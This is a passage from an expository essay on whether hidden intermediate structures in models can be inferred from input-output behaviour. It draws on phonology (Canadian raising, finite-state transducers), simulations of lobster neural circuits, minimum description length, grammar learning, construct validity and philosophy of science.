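Raising changes "writer" because t is voiceless, but not "rider", because d is voiced. Flapping then removes the consonant difference that caused the vowels to differ. If flapping came first, it would turn both words into *raɪɾər*. A flap is voiced, so raising would not apply, and the two words would sound the same.

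Martin Joos reported both outcomes in 1942. According to Idsardi's *Canadian Raising, Opacity and Rephonemicization*, Joos divided his speakers by how they pronounced "typewriter". Group A raised the vowel before the flap and Group B didn't. The later analysis explains this difference by giving both groups the same two rules in different orders. However, the evidence for Group B is thin, and by 1973 the linguist Jack Chambers reported that its pronunciation had disappeared.

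The intermediate form in Group A, *rʌɪtər*, looks indispensable because it is the only form that contains both the raised vowel and the voiceless consonant that explains it. The stored form has the t that causes raising, but its vowel isn't yet raised. The pronounced word has the raised vowel, but before a voiced sound, where the raising rule shouldn't produce it. Paul Kiparsky calls a rule "opaque" when the pronounced words obscure its conditions in this way. Baković's *Opacity and Ordering* traces much of the recent interest in such rules to the field's shift from ordered rules to constraints that apply all at once.

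### Removing the intermediate form

Speakers could produce exactly the same words without the intermediate form. *Regular Models of Phonological Rule Systems* (Kaplan and Kay, 1994) showed how to convert each rule of this kind into a finite-state transducer, a finite-state machine that reads symbols from one tape and writes symbols on another. The method requires that a rule not apply to the part of the word it has just rewritten. When two rules apply in sequence, the first machine writes on a tape that the second reads. Kaplan and Kay proved that a single machine can always replace the two "without incorporating any analog of the intermediate tape".

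In one analysis, the prefix in "impractical" and "intractable" has the stored form *iN*, where N is a nasal sound with no fixed place in the mouth. One rule turns N into m before p, b or m, and a second rule then turns any remaining N into n. The first rule leaves *iNtractable* unchanged, and the second turns it into *intractable*.

The combined machine has three states. When it reads N, it follows two branches at once. On one branch, it writes m and enters a state that it can leave only if the next symbol is p, b or m. On the other, it writes n and enters a state that it can't leave if the next symbol is one of those. For *iNtractable*, the next symbol is t, so the branch with m stops and the branch with n continues. For *iNpractical*, the opposite happens. The machine doesn't write down a partly changed word in either case.

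The same construction works for "writer". The machine reads r and writes it. When it reads aɪ, it follows two branches. One writes the raised vowel and can continue only if the next stored consonant is voiceless. The other writes the ordinary vowel and can continue only if that consonant isn't voiceless. The next symbol is t, so only the raised branch continues. The machine then follows one branch that writes t and one that writes a flap. An unstressed vowel comes next, so only the flap branch continues. The machine has gone from *raɪtər* to *rʌɪɾər* without ever writing *rʌɪtər*.

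Another way to eliminate the intermediate form is to apply the rules simultaneously. In Kimmo Koskenniemi's 1983 system, each rule is a condition on pairs of stored and pronounced symbols, and a pronunciation is correct if it meets every condition. One condition requires aɪ to appear as ʌɪ exactly when the next stored consonant is voiceless. Another requires t and d to appear as a flap between vowels after stress. The pair *raɪtər* and *rʌɪɾər* satisfies both. Kaplan and Kay showed that systems of this kind also reduce to finite-state machines.

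Koskenniemi's system can also express the difference between Joos's groups without any ordering. For Group B, raising depends on the next pronounced consonant instead of the next stored one. The pronounced consonant in "writer" is a flap, so the vowel stays low. In this system, the groups differ in whether a single condition refers to the stored or the pronounced form, rather than in the order of two hidden steps. Idsardi finds a hint of this idea as early as 1951, in Zellig Harris's statement that the raised vowel occurs before voiceless phonemes. A phoneme is a unit of the stored form, so Harris's condition already depended on the stored consonant rather than the flap.

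The ordered rules, the combined machine and the simultaneous conditions therefore produce the same output for every input, like the two boxes that double and add. No list of words, in any combination of contexts, can show whether speakers form *rʌɪtər* as an intermediate step.

### The stored form is also a hypothesis

Ashby's engineer set the input to a box with a dial, but linguists can't set the stored form of a word. They infer the stored t in "writer" partly from the t they can hear in "write". The stored forms of "mitre" and "cider" are less secure because no ordinary related word has an audible t or d in the same place. An analyst who assigns a t to "mitre" may therefore be relying on the raised vowel, which the t was supposed to explain.

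Inferring a stored form from its pronunciation is often ambiguous, even when the rules are known. Kaplan and Kay ran their combined machine in reverse. Given "intractable", it returned both *intractable* and *iNtractable*, because a pronounced n before t could come from n or N. Given "input", it returned only *input*, because an N before p would have become m. A dictionary of stored forms can remove the ambiguity, but its entries are also inferred.

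Pater's *Canadian Raising with Language-Specific Weighted Constraints* (2014) allows different stored forms. Its analysis goes from stored form to pronunciation in one step, and it can store "title" with a raised vowel and with a flap instead of a t between the vowels. Each candidate pronunciation receives penalties, and the one with the smallest total is chosen. The penalty is 4 for an ordinary vowel before a voiceless consonant in the same syllable, 2 for a raised vowel anywhere, 2 for an ordinary vowel before a flap, and 1 for changing the height of the stored vowel.

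"Psych", stored with an ordinary vowel, would incur a penalty of 4 if speakers left the vowel alone and 2 + 1 = 3 if they raised it, so they raise it. "Title", stored with a raised vowel, and "tidal", stored with an ordinary one, each incur a penalty of 2 if speakers keep the stored vowel and 2 + 1 = 3 if they change it. Before a flap, speakers therefore keep whichever vowel they have stored. At the end of a word such as "eye", keeping a raised vowel would incur a penalty of 2 and lowering it only 1, so a raised vowel could never be pronounced there.

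One of these penalties looks odd because a flap does not make a raised vowel before it easier to say or hear. Pater replied that languages contain other productive patterns with no such phonetic basis, and that experiments have found little evidence that people learn phonetically natural patterns more easily. He also described a procedure a learner could use to construct the penalty from mistakes.

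Pater's analysis and the ordered rules give different results for some possible stored forms. If an invented verb, "snite", is stored with an ordinary vowel and a t, the ordered rules raise the vowel in both "snite" and "sniter", while Pater's penalties alone raise it only in "snite". Pater presumed that native speakers would reject a pair with mismatched vowels, and pointed to existing proposals that would keep the vowel constant across related words. With one of those additions, his analysis would also raise both vowels.

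### Learning and new words

Defenders of intermediate forms reply that, besides accounting for the words people already say, a theory of language has to explain how children learn the pattern and how speakers extend it to new words and phrases.

Idsardi mainly argued against a proposal by Jeff Mielke, Mike Armstrong and Elizabeth Hume that speakers store raised and ordinary vowels as distinct sounds, and store separate versions of a word, such as "knife" and "knive-". His best examples are the mathematical terms "*i*th" and "*y*th". Idsardi and a small group of speakers from south-western Ontario raised the vowel in both. Children are very unlikely to hear either word while learning to talk, so these speakers must have applied a general pattern to a new case rather than memorised the raised vowel in childhood.

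He also reported a contrast in his own casual speech. In "Don't lie to me", he raises the vowel of "lie" before the t of "to", although he pronounces that t as a flap. In "He lied to me", the d of "lied" blocks raising and then merges with the t, again leaving a flap. A list of stored words can't account for this, because the context for raising exists only once the speaker puts the phrase together.

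This evidence is suggestive but limited. Some referees for Idsardi's article thought other speakers might not raise the vowel in "*i*th". Pater noted that linguists usually describe raising as confined to single words, which matched his own impressions, and called for a more controlled study of speakers like Idsardi. Even if the observations hold up, they count against memorised lists more than against Kaplan and Kay's combined machine. That machine gives the same pronunciations as the ordered rules even for new inputs, including "*i*th" and, if the rules extend across words, "lie to me".

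Learning could still distinguish ordered rules from the combined machine. A speaker with ordered rules who acquires flapping has to add one rule, and the raised vowels in "write" and "writer" need no further change. In the combined machine, raising and flapping share states, so the same change might require many revisions. The two learners could end with the same pronunciation but make different mistakes while learning it. This argument depends on assumptions about how people store and revise such knowledge. Speech errors are another source of evidence.

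The history of the pattern is a problem for a simple version of the ordered account. Bermúdez-Otero, in */aɪ/-raising, Stratal Phonology, and the life cycle*, points out that raising occurs before a flapped t even in dialects where raising is a gradual phonetic tendency, and in dialects where it is historically younger than flapping. In many theories, gradual phonetic processes come last and can use only the finished sequence of sounds, in which the t is already a flap. A new phonetic process should therefore treat "writer" and "rider" alike. He considers this a serious challenge, at least at first sight, to theories that pass a word through a fixed series of stages.

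### Twenty million circuits

Physiologists can measure many of the internal quantities that linguists have to infer. They can also simulate a mechanism with a huge number of settings and count how many give the same output.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) did this for a small circuit in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that drives stomach movements. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order. A group of pacemaker cells fires first, followed by the LP cell and then the PY cells.

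The model reduced this circuit to three neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. Prinz and colleagues chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all with realistic behaviour in isolation but different electrical properties. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths each and the other three, which act on PY, six. The strengths ran from zero, meaning no connection, to a level strong enough to override the receiving cell's own activity. They then simulated every combination:

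5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000 circuits.

About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, fired in the right order. To find circuits that also matched the rhythm in detail, Prinz and colleagues used recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the delays between bursts. They required every feature to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, 2.2% of the total.

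The surviving circuits were very different inside. They included all 150 combinations of the three neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every tested strength, including zero. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, all of the electrical properties and synaptic strengths that Prinz and colleagues chose to display differed by at least a factor of three.

A broad definition of "the same rhythm" might have produced this result by itself. To check, Prinz and colleagues took a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and searched for others that matched each one within 10% on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Most synaptic strengths still covered the full range within each group.

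Circuits with the same seven synaptic strengths could also produce quite different rhythms when their neurons differed. In some, one cell never fired or fired continuously, and in others the bursts came in the wrong order. So one could not infer the strength of most synapses from the rhythm alone, or predict the rhythm from the synapses alone.

However, the rhythm narrowed down some of the internal properties. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the tested range went up to 100. This synapse is also weak in the real animal. The fast, medium and slow groups used different versions of the pacemaker cell, so the speed of the rhythm gave some information about that cell. Within this model, an observer could use the rhythm to test a claim about the LP-to-PY synapse, but not most claims about the other synapses.

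A simulation shows which circuits could produce the rhythm, but real lobsters might use only a few of them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is an adequate way to decide how variable real circuits are. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, later reported that measured values of many of the important parameters in the crustacean ganglion vary two- to sixfold. That is far less than the range in the simulations, but still large for circuits whose normal rhythms are so similar.

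### Context, contrast and control

The simplest remedy is to record the context of every output. For the deterministic units A and B, a single output is then enough to identify the unit, whereas the record without contexts carried no information. If the units are also noisy, the noise limits how much information recording the context can restore. Suppose A gives s with probability 0.6 in context 1 and 0.4 in context 2, and B does the reverse. If the two contexts are equally common and unrecorded, no number of outputs will change the odds between A and B. Once the contexts are recorded, the observer again needs about 37 outputs to reach odds of 20 to 1.

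Records of one context may still be useless if that context neutralises the difference, so an investigator also needs contrasting environments. The Kerewe infinitive, for example, distinguishes p from h, but the form with *m* does not. For the crustacean circuit, investigators can get this contrast by changing the animal's surroundings. Marder described experiments on crabs that altered temperature, acidity and potassium levels. The crabs coped well with large changes, but extreme ones made the rhythm break down and exposed differences that the normal rhythm had concealed.

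Some environments make differences between individuals easier to see. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit* compared how a motor circuit fails in two species of crab. In the cold, most circuits failed in a similar way. The rhythm slowed, the LP neuron usually dropped out, and then the pacemaker cells failed. In the heat, the circuits failed in so many ways that no single description fitted them. Heat was therefore the better test for individual differences, even though both extremes eventually stopped the rhythm.

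Simulations show the same effect under more exact control. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* used 100 versions of a modified Prinz model, all with similar rhythms but widely different internal settings. Random changes to those settings made some versions lose the rhythm much sooner than others. All were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own electrical properties than to changes in the synapses.

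An experimenter who controls the input can choose an informative context instead of waiting for one to occur. If 99 contexts in 100 neutralise A and B and the remaining one separates them completely, a passive observer will wait 100 outputs on average for that context, while the experimenter needs only one. Linguists similarly control the input when they teach speakers an invented verb with an audible t, such as "snite", and ask them what they would call a person who does it. In a rhythmic circuit, the experimenter can inject current into a particular neuron at a chosen moment. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that such injections can shift the rhythm's timing in ways that reveal the strengths of connections between individual neurons, which the undisturbed rhythm may leave undetermined.

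## On what grounds do modellers justify levels they cannot observe?

Linguists and psychologists who posit hidden levels usually cannot test them directly, the way an experimenter can test a model of a circuit by injecting current into a chosen neuron. They defend the levels on other grounds, and one of the most common is economy, which was the argument for a single hidden plural ending in English.

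### Shorter descriptions

Suppose a box receives two symbols, each from a set of 30, and displays 0 or 1. A full table of its behaviour needs 30 × 30 = 900 entries. If the output depends only on which of three categories each symbol belongs to, a modeller can replace that table with 60 category assignments, 30 for each position, and a 3-by-3 table giving the output for each pair of categories. The categories are an intermediate structure, since they appear in neither the input nor the output.

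One can measure the saving in bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The full table takes 900 bits. Choosing one of three categories takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the shorter description takes 60 × 1.58 + 9, or about 104 bits.

In 1978, Jorma Rissanen turned this kind of comparison into a general rule called minimum description length. It selects the model H that gives the smallest value of

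L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D for someone who already has the model. The rule tolerates some errors but charges for them. If the category model gets an entry wrong, one can correct it by giving its position, which takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. The category model with its corrections remains shorter than the full table until there are about 80 exceptions.

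In Bayesian comparison, the probability of a model H given the data D is proportional to P(H) × P(D | H), the model's prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. Taking −log₂ of this product turns it into a sum of the same form as Rissanen's. A modeller who gives shorter models higher prior probabilities will therefore tend to choose the same model under both rules.

Even with equal priors, Bayesian comparison favours a model that spreads less probability over data nobody has observed. Suppose one model of a display allows only the numbers 1 and 2, and another allows every whole number from 1 to 10, with equal probabilities in each case. The first model gives each reading of 1 or 2 a probability of 1/2, and the second gives it 1/10. After six readings, all of them 1 or 2, the odds have shifted towards the first model by a factor of 5⁶, or 15,625, although a single 7 would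 have refuted that model.

*A new approach to the formulation and testing of learning models* (Hanna, 1966) proposed a related standard for psychology under the name "black-box theory of learning". Hanna wanted psychologists to measure how much information a learning model provides about people's responses, and how much it takes from the data used to estimate its parameters, instead of testing whether the model is true. Hanna's reason was that a model could pass every statistical test and still reveal little about behaviour.

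The saving in the 30-symbol example is too large to be an accident. Of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible tables of 0s and 1s, at most about 2¹⁰⁴ fit a model with three categories in each position. The saving shows that the table is regular, with at most three kinds of row and three kinds of column. But a box that stored all 900 entries separately would show the same regularity. To conclude that some part of the box represents the categories, a modeller needs a reason to think that the box itself uses the shorter description.

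### Grammars for the speech a child hears

In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010) used a Bayesian comparison to study a well-known claim in linguistics, that the words speakers produce in a line form phrases nested inside other phrases. For example, to turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. That "is" belongs to the main clause, and identifying it requires treating "the boy who is smiling" as a unit.

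Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few questions of this kind to learn the rule from them, and many linguists concluded that children must be born knowing that grammar works on phrases. Perfors and colleagues asked whether an ideal learner who could represent phrases, but had no initial preference for them, would infer them from ordinary speech.

Their data came from recordings of adults talking to a boy called Adam when he was between two and five. They replaced each word with its syntactic category, such as noun or auxiliary verb, and treated each distinct sequence of categories as a sentence type. After they removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complicated types, 21,671 sentences of 2,336 types remained.

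They then scored several grammars. A flat grammar lists every sentence type. A one-state grammar lets any category follow any other. Finite-state grammars build a sentence from one end to the other, while phrase-structure grammars can use the same rules for a noun phrase wherever it occurs. The table gives results for the hand-written grammars, including the best finite-state grammar and the best phrase-structure grammar. The scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, so numbers closer to zero are better.

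| Grammar | Rules | Prior (simplicity) | Fit to data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| One-state | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Finite-state | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Phrase-structure | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The finite-state grammar fits the data slightly better, but it has to repeat many of its rules for different positions in the sentence. The phrase-structure grammar has the better total by 101, which makes it e¹⁰¹, or about 10⁴³, times more probable. When Perfors and colleagues used a computer search to improve the hand-written grammars, the phrase-structure grammar's lead grew to 311. The flat list scored best when the data included only the eight most frequent sentence types, but a phrase-structure grammar scored best once the data included 268 types.

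The factor of 10⁴³ depended on counting each sentence type once. When Perfors and colleagues counted every utterance, including repetitions, the best finite-state grammar scored higher than the best phrase-structure grammar, at −135,704 against −145,729. The repetitions gave more weight to fit but added no variety that would favour a compact grammar.

Perfors and colleagues argued that speakers store common sentences such as "How's it going?" rather than building them afresh each time. In a model in which speakers could either construct a sentence or repeat a stored one, phrase structure again scored higher, at −133,659 to −133,958. The idea that speakers store sentences is reasonable, but it makes the evidence for one hidden structure depend on an assumption about another. They also noted that their search for the best mixture of the two processes was only partial.

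### Economical in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it uses. A language could, for example, use a single symbol for one particular irregular table of 900 entries. The table would then have a very short description, while the category model might have a long one.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, but a theorem from Andrei Kolmogorov's work on complexity limits the difference. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. If one model fits the data better than another, the difference in L(D | H) usually keeps growing as more data are collected and eventually exceeds any such constant.

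Input–output equivalent models all have the same L(D | H), the length of the data when encoded using the model. They differ only in L(H), the length of the model's own description. L(H) doesn't grow with the data, so a change of description language can reverse the ranking however many observations there are. Economy is therefore least reliable for choosing between models that outputs can't distinguish.

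Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) reported that for a wide class of languages, a learner can recover the exact generative model from samples alone. But the learner can't distinguish two models that give every sentence the same probability, because they generate the same samples. The grammars in Adam's data did give sentences different probabilities, but the choice of description language still matters. The original lead of 101 is about 146 bits in a total of nearly 40,000, and a different but sensible way of coding grammars might overturn it. The lead of 311 after the search, about 450 bits, is less likely to be overturned.

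A different objection is that real systems may be more complex than they need to be. The counting box has four states when two would be enough. Evolution modifies whatever structures an animal already has, and Francis Crick warned biologists that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, could be dangerous in their field.

It may also be unclear which resource a system economises on. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described two designs for a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences. One applies its rules of inference directly to English. The other first translates each sentence into an artificial language with a clearer logical form, so its rules can be simpler, but translating takes extra work. Similarly, a speaker who stores every plural uses more memory than one who forms plurals by rule, but carries out fewer steps. An argument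 from economy is stronger when a modeller has separate evidence of what is scarce in the system, such as memory or time.

### New inputs and enormous tables

A model that summarises old data can also predict new data. Suppose an observer has seen 300 of the 900 entries, enough to assign every symbol to a category. The category model then predicts the other 600, which a list of the first 300 cannot do. The probability of guessing all 600 correctly by tossing a coin is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, so a modeller who predicts them all correctly has done more than summarise old results.

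Perfors and colleagues ran tests of this kind. Their data from speech to one child, Adam, included sentences of the form "Eagles that are alive can fly", but no questions of the form "Can eagles that are alive fly?" Their phrase-structure grammars could still generate the question, while none of their hand-written finite-state grammars could. The difference was smaller on speech to another child, Sarah, where the phrase-structure grammar in the table covered 94.2% of the sentence types and the finite-state one covered 91.7%.

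A grammar can cover more new sentences by accepting too much. Of 191 ungrammatical types that Perfors and colleagues had left out, the phrase-structure grammar accepted 84 and the finite-state grammar 72. But the phrase-structure grammar rejected "Are eagles that alive can fly?", the incorrect question a learner would produce by moving the first auxiliary. This makes its success with the eagle example more convincing than the overall coverage figures.

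When two models give the same output for every input, testing them on new inputs can't favour either one, but modellers can sometimes rule out a complete lookup table because of its size. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour, and finds each reply by looking up the conversation so far. He argued that the machine could behave like an intelligent person without having any intelligence, so intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour. His argument required the machine to be possible only in principle, and in practice it would be far too big to build.

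A box of ordinary size that can respond sensibly to any sequence of 100 words can't have a separate stored entry for each one. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, such sequences. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The box must therefore use some of the same parts to deal with many different inputs, as a model with categories or phrases does.

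This is a good argument for some intermediate structure, but it doesn't show which one. It also fails for small domains, because 900 entries fit on a sheet of paper, and a person could memorise the plural of every noun they know. The argument also depends on the box succeeding on the whole range of inputs, but a tester can try only a few.

Block's discussion of a program by Joseph Weizenbaum shows that a few successes can mislead. The program imitated a psychiatrist by searching for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so it could answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It had about two hundred lines of code and fooled many people in short conversations. Someone who inferred from such a reply that the program had a model of family relationships would have been wrong.

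### Agreement among measures

Psychologists often posit a trait, such as anxiety, with no accepted standard for checking a test of it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such a trait a construct. Its meaning comes from what the paper calls a nomological network, a system of laws connecting constructs with one another and with things people can observe. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct.

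In the main example, scores on a test X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Test X might measure a tendency to anxiety or academic ambition.

Further studies then find that test scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much a painful shock disrupts intellectual work, and 0.68 with another anxiety questionnaire. The scores barely correlate with social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists could have substantial confidence in the test if the theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern.

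The argument is strongest when the observations have little else in common. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, psychologists had developed a scale using hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Professional actors later scored high on it, and so did hunters who had carelessly shot someone. It would be hard to find one description of observable behaviour that covered both groups, but Cronbach and Meehl said that any clinician familiar with the scale would have predicted both results from a rough theory of the underlying trait.

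Agreement can even make a test more trustworthy than the standard that first supported it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its results tended to match teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would trust the score and ask what had distorted the teachers' opinions.

Measures can agree because they share a fault. Cronbach and Meehl cited a reasoning test whose scores depended heavily on whether people tended to answer "probably true" or "certainly true", whatever the question. Two tests whose scores both depend on this habit could agree without measuring the same ability.

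Measures can also agree without any single cause behind them. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general ability wasn't needed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose a mind has ten independent components of equal importance, and each test draws on a random six of them. Two tests will share 3.6 components on average, so their average correlation will be 3.6 / 6 = 0.6. A psychologist might attribute this correlation to a single hidden ability, although there is none in this example.

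Cronbach and Meehl's method can expose some such errors if researchers use it. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed the recommendation to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Hypotheses tested in groups

When a predicted correlation fails to appear, Cronbach and Meehl distinguish three possible explanations. The test may not measure the construct, the theory of the construct may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the more general point in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because deriving a prediction also requires assumptions about instruments, conditions and other parts of the theory. If a hypothesis H and an assumption A together imply an observation O, and O doesn't occur,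 then at least one of H and A is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

A modeller can use this to protect a hidden level from almost any unwelcome result. But probabilities often make it unreasonable to blame the two equally. Suppose H starts with a probability of 0.6 and A with 0.9, independently of each other. O is certain if both are true and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise. If O doesn't occur, the probability of H becomes

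(0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.46 × 0.5) ≈ 0.13,

where 0.46 is the initial probability that H and A aren't both true. The probability of A falls only to about 0.78. Most of the blame goes to H because A had better support beforehand.

The figure of 0.9 for A needs its own evidence, preferably from experiments that don't depend on H. Cronbach and Meehl likewise recommended testing widely separated parts of the network, since a series of successful predictions is more impressive if each relies on different assumptions. They also required anyone who changed a theory after a failure to test the new version on fresh data. Otherwise, a modeller could keep a hidden level indefinitely by changing whatever surrounds it.

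### Can a theory do without its hidden terms?

If hidden terms are useful only because they connect observations, it seems that a scientist could connect the observations directly. Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958) uses floating objects to introduce this problem. "Wood floats on water; iron sinks in it" has exceptions, since some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron sphere can float. A better law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's.

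For the sake of the example, Hempel treated specific gravity as a hidden quantity and weight and volume as observable. But specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so one can put this quotient into the law and make all the same predictions, just as one could remove Hull's intervening variable by substitution.

B. F. Skinner used a similar argument against hidden causes in psychology. If a stimulus lawfully determines an inner state, and that state lawfully determines a response, then the stimulus and response are also lawfully related. A psychologist can study that relation and ignore the inner state.

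Hempel turned this into a dilemma. If theoretical terms connect observations, those connections can be stated without the terms, so the terms are unnecessary. If they don't connect observations, they are certainly unnecessary.

Specific gravity is an easy case because it has an explicit definition. The logician William Craig proved a much more general result in 1953. If there is a mechanical procedure for checking proofs in a theory, and another for sorting its terms into theoretical and observational ones, then one can construct a second theory that has no theoretical terms but exactly the same observational consequences.

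The construction begins by numbering all the proofs of the original theory. Whenever proof number n ends in a purely observational sentence S, the new theory has as an axiom "S and S and S …", with n copies of S. Each axiom is logically equivalent to its S, so the new theory has the same observational consequences as the old. The copies make it possible to check whether a given sentence is an axiom. One counts them, finds the proof with that number, and sees whether it ends in S.

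The new theory is awkward to use because its axioms normally form an infinite list with no visible organisation, and checking one requires going back to the proofs of the original theory. Kaplan and Kay's way of combining phonological rules is more practical because it produces a finite machine.

Hempel accepted Craig's result but denied that a theory's only purpose is to deduce observations from other observations. Scientists also want theories to be simple and to guide new research, and a list of known consequences gives no such guidance. When scientists introduce something like a magnetic field, they take it to exist independently of its known symptoms, so that they can later connect it with newly discovered ones.

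His other answer was that theories also support inductive inferences, which make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Suppose that, according to a theory, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, burns the skin, and bursts into flame in air above 30 °C. A chemist who finds a substance with all but the last of these properties may conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and will therefore burst into flame in air above that temperature.

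The theory doesn't state that everything with those five properties is white phosphorus, so this prediction doesn't follow by deduction. If "white phosphorus" is a theoretical term, the theory implies no factual statement in observational terms alone, because all of its statements would be trivially true if white phosphorus didn't exist. Craig's replacement would therefore lose the chemist's prediction.

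Philosophers disputed for more than a decade whether this makes theoretical terms logically indispensable. An opponent can write an observational rule that substances with the first five properties probably burst into flame in warm air. But a chemist who has never seen such a substance in warm air has no observations from which to derive the rule, while the theory gives a reason to expect the flames. This is a convincing defence of using hidden terms, though it leaves open whether anyone should believe in the things they name.

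### How much should a successful model make us believe?

Scientific realists think a successful theory gives us reason to believe in its hidden entities. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. If three-category models kept predicting the outputs of the 30-symbol box, a realist might infer that something inside the box really sorts the symbols into three categories.

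Larry Laudan replied in 1981 that successful theories of the past had posited things that scientists later abandoned, such as the luminiferous ether. Equivalent models create a more immediate difficulty. The box that doubles first and the box that adds first are equally successful, so success is no reason to believe in one's middle value over the other's. A realist needs another reason to choose between them, usually economy or fit with neighbouring theories.

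In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen defended constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. To accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate while remaining agnostic about its unobservable entities. That belief still goes well beyond the data, since it covers every observable event that nobody witnesses, past or future. Accepting the three-category model of the box would involve believing what it implies about all 900 entries, even if an observer had checked only 300.

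Van Fraassen called something observable if people could perceive it with their unaided senses in the right circumstances, so a part hidden inside a black box can still be observable. A gearwheel in a sealed machine is one example, and on his view someone who accepts a model containing it should believe it exists. An electric current in a nerve cell is unobservable even when an instrument measures it. His critics find this distinction arbitrary, and it is an odd one for a physiologist, who may have better evidence about the current than about the gearwheel.

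Structural realists take an intermediate position, which John Worrall revived in 1989 using the history of optics. Augustin-Jean Fresnel derived equations for the reflection and refraction of light from a theory of vibrations in an ether. Physicists later gave up the ether, but the equations survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Worrall concluded that we should believe what successful theories imply about the relations among hidden things and remain cautious about what those things are.

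A purely structural claim may be too weak to describe the inside of a box. The 30-symbol box's table of outputs is enough to establish that the symbols can be sorted into three classes so that the output depends only on the class. This would be true even if the box stored each entry separately. The mathematician Max Newman raised a general version of this objection against Bertrand Russell in 1928, arguing that if there are enough hidden things, some relation among them will have almost any structure we specify. To avoid the objection, a structural realist has to claim that the classes correspond to real causes inside the box, which brings back much of the commitment that structural realism was supposed to avoid.

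### Quine and Chomsky on equivalent grammars

The same question divided W. V. Quine and Noam Chomsky when they considered grammars that generate the same sentences. A very small example is a language whose only sentences are a, aa, aaa and so on. One grammar has the rules

S → aS,  S → a

and another has

S → Sa,  S → a.

Suppose one grammar has the rules S → aS and S → a, and another has the rules S → Sa and S → a. S stands for a sentence, and the arrow means that one may replace the symbol on the left with what is on the right. For aaa, the first grammar gives the grouping a(a(a)) and the second gives ((a)a)a. Both grammars have two rules of the same length. If they also have the same probability of stopping at each step, they give every sentence the same probability. No collection of sentences can then favour either grammar, and minimum description length gives no reason to prefer one.

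In a 1970 article, Quine distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour guided by it. If two grammars both generate exactly the sentences of a language, its speakers' behaviour fits both. Quine thought a rule could guide speakers only if they knew it and could state it, and ordinary speakers can't state the rules that linguists write. Chomsky nevertheless held that a speaker could have one of two equivalent grammars in mind, and not the other, without knowing it. Quine asked what evidence could show this, and suspected that linguists were attributing their own choice of description to the speaker.

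Chomsky replied that Quine was holding linguistics to a standard that no science meets. Physicists also choose between theories when the available data don't settle which is true, and nobody concludes that there is no fact about which one is. He also rejected the idea that the only relevant evidence is the sentences a grammar generates. If all children begin with the same capacity for language, facts about Japanese can bear on the correct grammar of English, because a theory of that capacity has to allow for children learning both.

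Quine's demand for evidence was fair, but it's too strict to require that speakers be able to state a rule before it can guide them. People can't state how they keep their balance either, and physiologists still investigate the process. Chomsky's wider evidence could in principle meet Quine's demand. Suppose linguists found that children learning other languages always group repeated elements to the right. They would then have some reason to choose the first grammar for speakers of the a-language, even though both grammars generate the same sentences. This reasoning assumes that all children start with the same capacity, so, as Duhem's point implies, the linguists would be testing that assumption too. They would have a stronger case if they could also derive different predictions from the two grammars about how speakers learn or lose the language.

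## Which claims about hidden structure can inputs and outputs refute?

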